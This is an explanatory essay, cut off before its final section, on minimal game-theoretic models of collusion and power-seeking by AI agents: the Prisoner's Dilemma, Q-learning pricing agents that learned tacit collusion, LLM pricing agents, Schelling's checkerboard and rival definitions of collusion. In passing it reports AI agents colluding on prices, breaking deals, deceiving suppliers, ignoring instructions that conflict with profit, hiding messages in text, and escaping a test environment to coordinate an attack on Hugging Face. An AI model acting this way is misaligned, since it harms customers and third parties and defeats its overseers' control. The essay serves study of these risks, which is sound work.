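# Minimal game-theoretic models of collusion and power-seeking by AI agents

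## Games, objectives and learning agents

A minimal game-theoretic model is a game with a few players, a few moves and stated payoffs. Researchers build one to find out whether some outcome can happen at all, without claiming that it resembles a real system in detail. In work on AI, they mostly use such models to study two worries about software agents, which are programs that choose actions on somebody's behalf. One worry is collusion, in which agents coordinate to benefit themselves at the expense of someone else or of the purpose they are meant to serve. The other is power-seeking, in which agents acquire far more general ability to achieve goals than their task requires. Both behaviors are most puzzling when the agents' instructions look harmless.

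*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known study of two pricing programs in a simulated market, one for each of two sellers. Each program's only reward was its own seller's profit. The programs could not send each other messages, had no instruction to cooperate, and started with no knowledge of how customers respond to prices. With a unit cost of 1, one round of ordinary competition between well-informed sellers would have produced prices of about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, the programs settled well above the competitive price and somewhat below the single owner's. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the single owner's profit, their profits averaged about 85 per cent in the setting that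 the researchers examined most closely.

Nobody had asked for this, which raises two general questions. Under what conditions can agents with harmless objectives come to collude or gather power? And how much can we prove about this with a toy market? Some caution is due because the programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that this method is widespread in commercial pricing.

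### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game that captures the sellers' situation. It has two players, A and B. Each has two actions, cooperate and defect, and picks one without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for a player. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
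| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so cooperation is a dominated action, meaning that another action does better whatever the other player does. The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

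In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write the four payoffs as T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0). Any numbers in that order lead to the same equilibrium.

The pricing market's payoffs follow this order too. Suppose each seller can charge only 1.92, which counts as cooperating, or 1.47, which counts as defecting. Under the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues, each seller earns a profit of about 0.34 per round if both charge the high price and 0.22 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns about 0.37 and the one with the higher price 0.12.

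When the Prisoner's Dilemma is used to model collusion, mutual cooperation harms people outside the game, although it is usually treated as the good outcome. Duclaux and colleagues likewise use mutual cooperation to represent collusion, for example when AI systems assigned to report on each other both stay silent. The temptation to defect also appears in practice. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three language models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

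In a repeated game, players play the same game many times and can react to what happened before. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as "cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect". Mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium because defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, and Duclaux and colleagues note that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not explain how players would reach it.

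The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much a player values future payoffs. The player multiplies a payoff by this number for each round of delay. At 0.95, the value in the main pricing experiment, a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 now, and a profit of 1 ten rounds away is worth about 0.60. At 0, only the current round counts. How patient players must be to cooperate depends on the payoffs, but greater patience clearly helped in the simulations. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the programs' profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

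### Agents that learn

The equilibrium concept describes which strategies are consistent with one another, but not how a program would acquire one. The usual starting point for explaining that is the Markov decision process, which describes a problem facing a single decision-maker. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a reward after each action, and a rule, possibly involving chance, that determines the next state from the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In the pricing market, each program's actions were the 15 prices it could choose. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states, and the reward was the round's profit.

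Q-learning is a way of finding a good policy without knowing the rule that moves the world from state to state. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates how much the action will earn in that state, counting later rounds at their discounted value. After each round the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + δ × best Q in the next state]

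δ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the program takes an action whose entry is 10, earns 3, and arrives in a state whose best entry is 12. The bracket equals 3 + 0.95 × 12 = 14.4, so the entry moves from 10 to 10.66. Most of the time the program picks the action with the highest entry, but it must sometimes try others, or it would never find out what they earn. The pricing programs chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. Nobody supplies a strategy at any stage, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) stresses, but learning this way is slow. The table had 3,375 entries, only one of which changed per round, and with mid-range settings the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle.

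Q-learning has been proved to reach the best policy for a single learner in a Markov decision process under certain conditions, including that the rules of the environment stay the same over time. A second learner in the market violates that condition, because each program's environment now contains a rival whose behaviour changes as it learns. No general theorem guarantees that two such programs will settle down, or that they will settle on an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check the outcomes after the runs. They found that nearly all runs settled, and that about half ended in a Nash equilibrium in the setting they studied most closely. Even with the other runs included, the programs earned on average only 0.2 per cent less than they would have with a perfect reply to the rival.

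A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by repeatedly sending it a description of the situation and carrying out the action it writes back. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built pricing agents this way for the same market. In every round, the model received its instructions, the unit cost, prices from up to 100 past rounds with its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. It returned some reasoning, new notes and a price.

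Such an agent has no table of values, and its internal parameters stay fixed from one round to the next. Anything it learns about the market is kept in the history and the notes. It does not start without knowledge, however. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that the text used to train language models includes textbook chapters on competition and on oligopoly, the economics of markets with few sellers. One can still describe the market it faces as a decision process with profit as the reward, but the model receives the profit only as text, and no update rule pushes it towards earning more. These agents also reach supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the equilibrium of a single round of competition, faster. Those of Fish and colleagues were charging such prices by the end of runs of 300 rounds.

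### Three grades of benign objective

The objectives "earn profit" and "give correct verdicts" both sound benign. "Benign" can be defined more or less strictly, and three levels of strictness are worth distinguishing.

- **Harmless in its wording.** The objective names no harm, no collusion and no power.
- **Harmless when pursued alone.** One agent pursues it while everyone else carries on as before, and nobody is worse off in the way that matters.
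- **Harmless in company.** The effects stay harmless when other agents pursue objectives of their own and adapt to one another.

The pricing objective contained no explicit instruction to collude. The Q-learners received only a profit figure. The language-model agents were told to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", with no mention of rivals or restraint.

It also passes when one agent pursues it alone, meaning that no other agent adapts, not that there is no other seller. A lone seller will tend to charge a monopoly price whether a person or a program sets it. Suppose instead that there is a rival whose price is fixed. If that price is 1.47, the demand formula makes 1.47 the most profitable reply, and customers pay what they paid before. If the rival's price is 1.92, the most profitable reply is about 1.66, and customers gain from the undercutting.

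When the rival also adapts, the programs' objectives stay the same but fail to keep prices from rising towards the level a single owner would choose.

Something similar seems to happen outside simulations. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in markets with two sellers, prices rose when both used pricing algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a similar finding that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. These results match the pattern of algorithms that are harmless alone but harmful together. However, firms rarely disclose what their software does, so this evidence cannot show that the mechanism is the one in the simulated market.

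That pattern makes testing difficult. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They warn that combining individually innocuous systems can produce harmful goals or capabilities. A seller who tests a pricing program against a record of its rivals' past prices is testing it in isolation, so the program will pass even if it would collude with rival programs that respond to its prices.

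A grade applies to an objective together with the agents and the setting, so the same stated objective can receive different grades. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory of past prices but kept the profit reward, the programs priced close to the competitive level. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three recent language models, each given a simulated vending machine and a year to make as much money as it could. The models did not collude in four games in which they competed at one location. However, all three deceived their suppliers. This harm doesn't require a rival seller, so in that setting the objective fails even when one agent pursues it alone.

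### What was written, what was rewarded, what was acquired

The word "objective" can refer to three different things. The written objective is what the principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) puts into words. The training reward is a number that the training process is designed to increase. The acquired goal is the result that the trained system's behaviour actually tends towards.

For the Q-learning sellers, the objective, the reward and the learned behaviour nearly coincide. The written objective is profit, the reward is each round's profit, and the prices set by the finished tables earn almost as much as the best possible reply to the rival would. The case is strong partly because the high prices cannot be explained by a mismatch between reward and objective or by poor learning.

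A language-model agent is instructed to pursue one objective but was trained on others. The principal writes "maximize profit" into the instructions. The developer trained the model much earlier, first to predict the next fragment of text and then, as Fish and colleagues describe it, on how satisfied people would be with its responses. Profit in this market was never the reward. It is hard to say what goal the system acquired during training, and the same researchers call the "intentions" of such models opaque even to their developers. There are hints that the written objective does not settle which goal the agent pursues. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with a smaller model distilled from, or trained to imitate, a larger one by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The smaller model seemed reluctant to do anything that would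 reduce its profit, even when its instructions explicitly gave it other aims.

An objective's wording can be checked for harmlessness by reading the instructions. Whether the objective is harmless in practice, when the agent acts alone or with other agents, depends on the goal the agent acquired in training, which can't be determined from the instructions. A minimal model avoids this problem by assuming that players pursue exactly the payoffs in its table, so its results apply to a trained system only to the extent that the system also pursues those payoffs.

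## What a minimal model can show about a claim of impossibility

A minimal model is therefore a poor basis for predicting what trained systems will do. It is better suited to checking claims that something cannot happen. A claim of impossibility covers every case that meets its conditions, and a single contrary case refutes it. Three such claims come up in discussions of AI agents:

1. Agents that nobody has told to collude, and that cannot talk to one another, cannot collude.
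2. Agents with different or opposed goals will check one another and will not side together.
3. An agent with no built-in wish for power will not seek it.

The claim about collusion draws on the idea that colluding means agreeing, and that agreeing takes words. Few people defend it without qualification. Economists who doubt that pricing programs collude tend to make a weaker claim. Ulrich Schwalbe, for instance, argued in a 2018 review that collusion between algorithms is harder and less inevitable than legal scholars often assumed.

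The claim about different goals is true in one special case, when two agents' payoffs always add up to the same total. Whatever one gains the other loses, so no joint plan can benefit both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 2 if both defect, so together they can gain 4 by coordinating. With three agents, two can join to take from the third even when the total for all three is fixed. Eric Drexler, who writes about the safe use of advanced AI, makes the more careful argument that collusion would be hard to start and sustain among deliberately diverse systems.

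Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, defended the claim about power in a 2019 Scientific American article. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, that humans have this drive because of how they evolved, and that AI systems, which have a different origin, have no reason to share it.

These claims are that collusion requires an instruction or a channel for talking, that an alliance requires shared goals, and that power-seeking requires a wish for power. A case in which the outcome occurs without its supposed requirement refutes the claim.

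### Schelling's checkerboard

The most discussed minimal model of this kind is about housing. The economist Thomas Schelling suspected that mild preferences for living apart would be enough to produce sharp racial segregation in American cities, which many people believed must come from deliberate policy or strong preferences. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes the model Schelling built to support this idea.

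The model uses an 8 × 8 grid, with dimes and pennies standing for two groups of people. The reader scatters the coins over the grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin counts as content if at least one-third of the coins on the adjacent squares (up to eight squares) are of its own kind. A discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if the move makes other coins discontented. Moves continue until every coin is content.

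This rule permits a thoroughly mixed city. If dimes and pennies alternate across the whole board, a coin in the middle has four like neighbours out of eight and a coin in a corner has one out of three, so nothing moves. But in a less regular mixture, one move can easily set off others. A dime with three dimes and five pennies around it stays, because its share of like neighbours is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If one of the three dimes leaves, the share falls to 2/7, or 28.6 per cent, and this dime leaves as well, which lowers the share for the dimes that remain. An arrival can have the same effect. A penny with two pennies among its six neighbours just meets the threshold, but if a dime moves in beside it, the penny's share also drops to 2/7.

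Schelling reported a very strong tendency for the coins to form separate clusters, and Sugden found the same when he ran the model on a computer. The rule doesn't require this clustering, since a coin stays put even when it is outnumbered two to one.

Schelling wrote that such simple demonstrations can discredit propositions beginning with "It stands to reason that", though the propositions may still be true. Segregation in a particular American city may well result from policy or strong prejudice, and the model only refutes the argument that nothing else could have caused it.

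### From a credible model to a changed belief

It isn't obvious why moving coins that represent residents around a checkerboard should change anyone's mind about real cities. The philosopher of science Till Grüne-Yanoff offered an answer in 2009. Casini (2014) quotes his strict definition in *Not-so-minimal Models*: minimal models lack any similarity to the world, are not constrained by natural laws, and do not isolate any real factor in the way that an experiment isolates one cause from the others. The argument has three premises.

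1. A minimal model need not resemble any real system.
2. If the model is credible, it presents a relevant possibility, meaning a way things could be that bears on the claim in dispute.
3. A relevant possibility that contradicts a claim of impossibility is a reason to be less confident in that claim.

We can therefore learn about the world from a model that does not resemble it. Learning, in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, requires a justified change in how confident we are, so a model that merely suggests a new hypothesis is not enough. Schelling's model should make us less confident that segregation requires strongly segregationist preferences.

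The premise about credibility comes from Sugden, who compares a good model to a realistic novel. The novelist invents people and places but has to convince us that people and places like them could exist. We object if someone acts out of character or a historical novel contains an anachronism, but not because the events never took place. Sugden likewise sees Schelling's checkerboard as a possible city alongside real ones such as New York and Philadelphia. He asks that a model's assumptions fit together naturally and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. Psychology and sociology, for example, support Schelling's assumption that many people have at least mild preferences about their neighbours.

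Sugden also wants to infer more from the model than Grüne-Yanoff does. He points out that Schelling discusses at some length how baseball players choose tables in a training-camp cafeteria, which would be redundant if Schelling only wanted a counterexample. On Sugden's reading, seeing the same pattern in model cities and real ones gives us some reason to suspect the same cause. He held to that view in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), while accepting that many modellers see their work as an exploration of concepts. At the other extreme, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2026) recalls that he never thought of a model as a description of the real world or a tool for prediction, and came to regard models in economic theory as fables.

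### Does a model need a tie to its target?

Roberto Fumagalli argues against this reasoning in two papers, *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). He objects that its defenders never explain which properties of a minimal model are supposed to justify the change in confidence. He argues that if a model has no link to its target, the thing we want to know about, its behaviour gives us no reason to revise our beliefs about the target. Anything we learn must come from extra information or presuppositions about the target that we add ourselves.

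An obvious reply is that hardly any model is minimal in this extreme sense. Casini observes that Schelling interprets his coins as people and his squares as places to live. Without some similarity between a model and the world, he argues, it would be a mystery how we could learn anything about the world from the model, even that a certain claim is false. He therefore treats similarity as a matter of degree and calls a model "minimal" only when the similarity is weak. Fumagalli anticipated this reply, arguing that if no model meets the strict definition, the thesis that we can learn from minimal models is empty, and if we loosen the definition to admit models with some link to reality, the thesis becomes trivial.

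Fumagalli seems to be right about the strict definition, but this undermines the use of simple models less than his titles suggest. His later abstract, *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, allows that highly idealised models may well give us knowledge of what is possible. The exchange does rule out basing a conclusion solely on a model's simplicity and coherence. The modeller also has to say which features of the model correspond to something real, and why we should believe that they do.

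In models of AI agents, the assumption that most needs support is the one about the agents' objective. Sugden (2023) points out that in economics, the principle that agents maximise something is purely formal until we add a hypothesis about what they maximise. A payoff table supplies such a hypothesis, but it may be false of a trained system.

Some of these models have an advantage over Schelling's. He used dimes to stand for residents, whereas Calvano and colleagues used actual pricing programs. Those programs are a counterexample to the claim that no software agent can learn to keep prices high unless somebody instructs it to or lets it communicate, even if the simulated market doesn't resemble a real one. Resemblance does matter for narrower claims, such as claims about language models that set petrol prices. A model that consists of a payoff table and a proof lacks this advantage, because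 nobody has built its players.

### Credible but impossible

We cannot directly observe whether something is possible, so the argument uses credibility as a sign of possibility. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, doubts that this sign is reliable. Treating imagination as a guide to possibility raises a similar problem, because people can apparently imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, which is impossible.

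Her main examples are stories. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police use people who can foresee crimes to arrest the culprits in advance. The plot is coherent, although such foresight would require later events to cause earlier ones. Another story, from the early twentieth century, features a huge generator that disturbs the ether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all space. A reader who did not know that physicists had abandoned this idea would have had no reason to find the story incredible. If models are credible in the same way as stories, some credible models will describe impossible systems.

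If a defender said that models are credible in some stricter sense, the comparison with novels could no longer be used to explain what credibility is or why we are good at judging it, and both would need a new explanation. A more promising defence is that a judgement of credibility counts only if the right background knowledge informs it. Sjölin Wirling objects that nobody has specified this knowledge or how we get it. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough, because Schelling was not trying to show that segregation with mild preferences is compatible with physics, and the social sciences have few laws of their own to use instead.

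In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling suggests treating a model as a counterpart of the real system that is similar in the relevant respects, so that what happens in the model is evidence of what could happen in the system. Somebody still has to decide which respects are relevant, but that is easier than deciding whether a story feels believable. For AI agents, one relevant respect is whether anyone could build the model's players. A Q-learning program is easy to build, but nobody can build a player that works out the best response to every possible future.

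### Which kind of possibility?

Philosophers use the term "how-possibly explanation" for an account of how something could come about, as distinct from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what did bring it about. William Dray, who introduced the term "how-possibly" in 1957, applied it to events that people had thought impossible, but many writers now use it for any account of possible causes.

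*How-possibly explanations in economics* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2021) distinguishes two senses of "possibly". Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know about the actual world rules it out. It is objectively possible if it could happen, or could have happened, even if we know it did not.

Their example of epistemic possibility is Paul Krugman's 1979 model of trade. Older theories explained trade by differences between countries, for instance in technology, but by then similar countries were selling each other similar goods, such as cars. Krugman showed that economies of scale could produce trade between countries with the same tastes, technology and resources. Nothing known at the time ruled this out as the real cause, so his model gave economists a possible explanation to test.

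A 2002 simulation of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Robert Axelrod and colleagues illustrates objective possibility. The players met in groups of four. In one version they had fixed neighbours on a map, in another they got new random partners every round, and in a third they kept the random partners they got at the start. Players who kept their random partners did as well as those with fixed neighbours, and both did better than players whose partners kept changing. This contradicted the common assumption among researchers that cooperation depends on geographic clustering. The argument didn't require that people at the time lived in stable random networks, and nobody claimed that they did.

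To refute a claim of impossibility, we need an objective possibility of the kind that the claim denies. In Sjölin Wirling's example, showing that faster-than-light travel involves no deep contradiction does not rebut the claim that the laws of nature forbid it. Economists have had a similar dispute about general equilibrium, a state in which all markets in an economy clear at once. Mark Blaug dismissed proofs that such a state exists as mathematics about a virtual economy. Wade Hands replied that the economy in the proofs will never exist but breaks no law of logic or nature.

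"Cannot collude" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says it probably means that no agents we could build would collude, or that none would in a real market. They are seldom denying that collusion is mathematically possible, which is all that a collusive equilibrium in a payoff table shows. The pricing experiment partly answers the stronger claims because its programs learned to set high prices. But they learned so slowly that one could still deny that such programs would do so in the time a real market allows.

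Some writers think the distinction between the two senses dissolves the debate about minimal models, because the two sides are talking about different things. Fumagalli disagrees, arguing in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* that a model with no link to its target cannot by itself justify a claim of objective possibility about that target either.

### From possible causes to actual ones

Casini thinks that Grüne-Yanoff concedes too much, and that a very simple model can sometimes explain what actually happens. One of his examples is a financial market that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated in 1999. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect all available information and change only when news arrives, so a large swing requires dramatic news. In the simulation, some traders buy when the price is below an asset's underlying value and sell when it is above. Others follow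 the price trend and the mood of other traders. Traders switch between the two approaches based on which is more profitable. The news is random and has no dramatic periods, yet calm trading gives way to bursts of large price changes, as in real markets. The bursts come when the share of trend-followers passes a critical level.

The simulation contradicts the claim that large swings need large news. Casini argues that it also supports the conclusion that real swings arise from the way traders influence one another. His reasons are that its psychological assumptions are more plausible than those of the standard theory, that similar feedback produces similar patterns in physics and biology, and that the result holds up when the modellers vary the starting conditions, the parameters and the modelling assumptions.

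His other example, a second simulated market, suggests some caution. Its traders do not switch between groups but develop trading rules through a process modelled on natural selection. The same bursts appear if the traders learn fast and disappear if they learn slowly, though Casini admits that learning speed has no clear counterpart in real markets. He can attribute the bursts in both models to a common cause, the differences between traders. But if two mechanisms can produce the same pattern, we can't tell from the pattern which one is at work in a real market. The evidence about pricing software at petrol stations has the same weakness.

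### Never, rarely and always

A counterexample to "this never happens" shows that it can happen, but not whether it happens once in a million cases or in nine cases out of ten. A small calculation shows how little a model helps us tell which.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 60 per cent to "never", 30 per cent to "rarely" and 10 per cent to "often". A modeller then presents a credible model in which the outcome occurs. Assume the chance of finding such a model was 80 per cent if the outcome is possible, however common it is, and 10 per cent if it is impossible. To revise the starting probabilities with Bayes' rule, we multiply each one by the matching chance, which gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.08, and divide each product by their sum, 0.38. The last column of the table shows the result if credible models are just as easy to find when the outcome is impossible, which is the situation that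 worries Sjölin Wirling.

| | Before | After, if credible models seldom mislead | After, if credibility is no guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 16% | 60% |
| Rarely | 30% | 63% | 30% |
| Often | 10% | 21% | 10% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. "Rarely" was three times as probable as "often" before the model appeared, and it still is afterwards. Even a conclusive counterexample, which would reduce "never" to zero, would leave the other two at 75 and 25 per cent. Only evidence that is more likely if the outcome is common than if it is rare would change their ratio, such as the frequency of collusion in a fair sample of real markets. The share of simulation runs that end in high prices cannot replace such evidence, because it depends on settings the researchers chose.

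The same method works against claims of inevitability. A single case in which profit-seeking programs don't learn to collude refutes the claim that they always do. The programs that Calvano and colleagues ran without memory of past prices are such a case. Models with several agents can likewise contradict the claim that a struggle for power is inevitable. A model that refutes "never" doesn't conflict with one that refutes "always", because both claims can be false.

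### Four questions to ask about a model

A model contradicts a claim of impossibility only if its conditions match those of the claim. The simulated pricing market contradicts the claim that agents cannot collude without instructions or communication. It is much weaker evidence about agents with different kinds of goals, since both programs had the same kind of objective, and it is no evidence about whether a single agent will seek power.

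Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien note that a model can show that something is genuinely possible and still be of no use if nobody seriously believed otherwise. If sceptics say only that collusion between programs is difficult, a model in which it happens does not refute them. But people can rely on a claim without stating it, as researchers did when they took geographic clustering for granted. A firm that tests its pricing program only against a record of past prices is relying on something close to the claim that collusion is impossible, whether or not anyone there would defend it.

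A model can't show that a result arises without some ingredient if its assumptions include that ingredient. The fault is not merely that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which is true of every formal model. Schelling would have shown nothing new if his rule had moved each coin until all its neighbours matched. A model of unprompted collusion has this fault if each program's reward includes its rival's profit, and so does a model of power-seeking if the payoffs reward holding resources for their own sake. Sugden describes another warning sign, an arbitrary mixture of players who are highly rational in one situation and follow rough rules of thumb in another. This suggests that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

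A model's result may survive small changes to its assumptions. Sugden expects, for example, that Schelling's coins would still separate on a board of triangles or hexagons, because the squares do not seem to drive the result. A refutation of "never" does not need this robustness, since one case is enough, however fragile. But a real system will never match a model's settings exactly, and a fragile result gives little reason to expect the same from a system that is merely close. Varying the assumptions also shows which of them matter. Memory of past prices mattered in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, so applying the result to a real pricing program requires knowing whether that program keeps track of what its rivals charged.

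## What counts as collusion between AI agents

The definition of "collude" also affects whether a model contradicts the claim that agents cannot collude without instructions or communication. In ordinary use, the word suggests a secret agreement at somebody else's expense. Hammond and colleagues add that most classic examples, such as price-fixing, break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition from economics: a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms that gains an advantage at the expense of others.

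These descriptions are hard to apply to software because it is unclear what a pricing program intends, and existing law may not cover what it does. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions that omit some of the usual elements.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate with each other and tacit if they only watch and respond to each other's behaviour. Two petrol station owners collude explicitly if they settle a price by telephone, and tacitly if each stops cutting prices after noticing that the other always matches the cut. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues could only collude tacitly, because the only information they had about each other was the previous round's prices. A result from a model in which agents exchange messages cannot contradict a claim about agents that cannot communicate.

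The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear for AI agents than for people. Hammond and colleagues expect it to break down for agents whose communication looks very different from ours. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text, so their collusion may be explicit even when the transcript shows no agreement.

### Colluders gain and victims lose

In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) start from an account of collusion with three elements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. They keep only the third. They argue that the harm is the same without secrecy, and they do not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

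Their definition compares two joint policies. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent in the game. In the restatement by Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, a joint policy is weakly collusive relative to a baseline if it meets three conditions:

- There are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent is both.
- Every colluder has a higher expected payoff than under the baseline, with later rewards discounted.
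- Every victim has a lower one.

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both the joint policy and the baseline are Nash equilibria. Both versions require harm to a victim, but neither requires intent or communication.

The victim has to be a player in the game, so to apply the definition to the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can add a customer who makes no moves and gets 4 if both sellers defect and 0 if both cooperate. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each seller's payoff from 1 to 3 and lowers the customer's from 4 to 0, so mutual cooperation is weakly collusive relative to mutual defection. In a single round it isn't strongly collusive, because either seller could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

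Whether an outcome counts as collusion depends on the baseline it is compared with. Mutual cooperation is not collusion between A and B if the baseline is the outcome in which only B defects, because B's payoff falls from 5 to 3. The definition also applies whether or not the victim deserved to lose. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI agent that tries to hack a data centre and is caught by a monitoring system, which alerts a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the auditor gain at the agent's expense, so by this definition they have colluded against it.

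The equilibrium condition is also hard to check in trained systems. Zeng and Rudzicz tested language models only for weak collusion, using the scores the models earned in two games. Language models don't necessarily play Nash equilibria, and checking whether these did would have required a separate analysis.

### Retaliation as part of the definition

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses a stricter definition and bases on it a penalty that discourages retaliation during learning. The definition relies on the economist Dilip Abreu's concept of a simple penal code, which specifies a normal path of play and a punishment path for each player. Everyone follows the normal path until one player departs from it, then everyone switches to that player's punishment path. If a player departs from a punishment path, everyone switches to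 the punishment path for that player. If several players depart at once, everyone stays on the current path.

The code must also be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it at any stage, even after another player has done so. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. A player's gain from departing once must never exceed its loss from the later punishment.

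Under this definition, strategies are collusive if they implement a non-trivial simple penal code and leave a third party worse off than repeating the single-round equilibrium would. A code is trivial if its punishment paths are the same as its normal path, as when both sellers charge 1.47 regardless of what happened before. If the players are patient enough, the strategy "cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect" gives a non-trivial code. Its normal path is mutual cooperation, and its punishment is permanent defection.

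The definition requires equilibrium and harm to a third party, but not intent or communication. It sets the baseline, and it needs only a measure of the third party's welfare, so customers don't have to be players. One gap is that the formal definition doesn't require colluding agents to earn more than in the single-round equilibrium, although Sivachandran and Paleja informally describe them as doing so.

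Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a demanding test. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so only the runs by Calvano and colleagues that ended in a Nash equilibrium, about half in their main setting, could pass. Sivachandran and Paleja themselves assume in their model that colluding Q-learners follow a penal code. The programs' observed behaviour supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

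### Communication followed by harmful action

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) propose leaving payoffs out of the definition of collusion. They argue that language models may have no coherent preferences, and that the definition should depend on whether agents take actions that an outside party, such as a platform operator, considers harmful. Their example is a recent incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test environment, set up channels to communicate with one another and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack harmed Hugging Face, but no agent lost by it, and it isn't obvious that any agent gained.

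They also argue that the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues reintroduces intent, because it assigns a utility to every agent. This claim seems too strong, because we can add up an agent's profits or scores without supposing that the agent wants them.

In place of payoffs, Rose and colleagues label each available action as either collusive or socially beneficial. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if:

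- all its members have communicated with one another, whether directly, through other agents or by observing each other's past actions;
- this communication leads every member to take the collusive action; and
- without the communication, they would not have taken it.

Checking the causal condition would require replaying events with the communication removed. This is often impossible, so in practice they use a weaker version that requires only communication and a correlated harmful action. Both versions require communication and harm, but not intent or equilibrium. Observing past actions counts as communication, so the condition also covers much of what Idowu and colleagues call tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves "without direct communication".

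### Unwanted cooperation

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition does not require intent, communication, equilibrium or an identifiable victim. It also covers agents whose interests do not conflict, such as two agents that share a wrong goal. Unlike sellers who fix prices, these agents are not tempted to undercut each other.

The difficulty is deciding whose wishes determine what is unwanted. Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem in preventing collusion. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that there is no deeper concept of collusion than the one in its title. When developers train agents to coordinate on large programming tasks, the agents acquire abilities they can also use to coordinate against our wishes.

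One commenter on the essay proposed secrecy as the distinguishing feature of collusion. But people called the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident collusion even though, according to the investigation quoted in the discussion, the agents only rarely seemed to want to avoid detection by humans. And few people would say that friends who secretly plan a surprise party are colluding.

### Four hard cases

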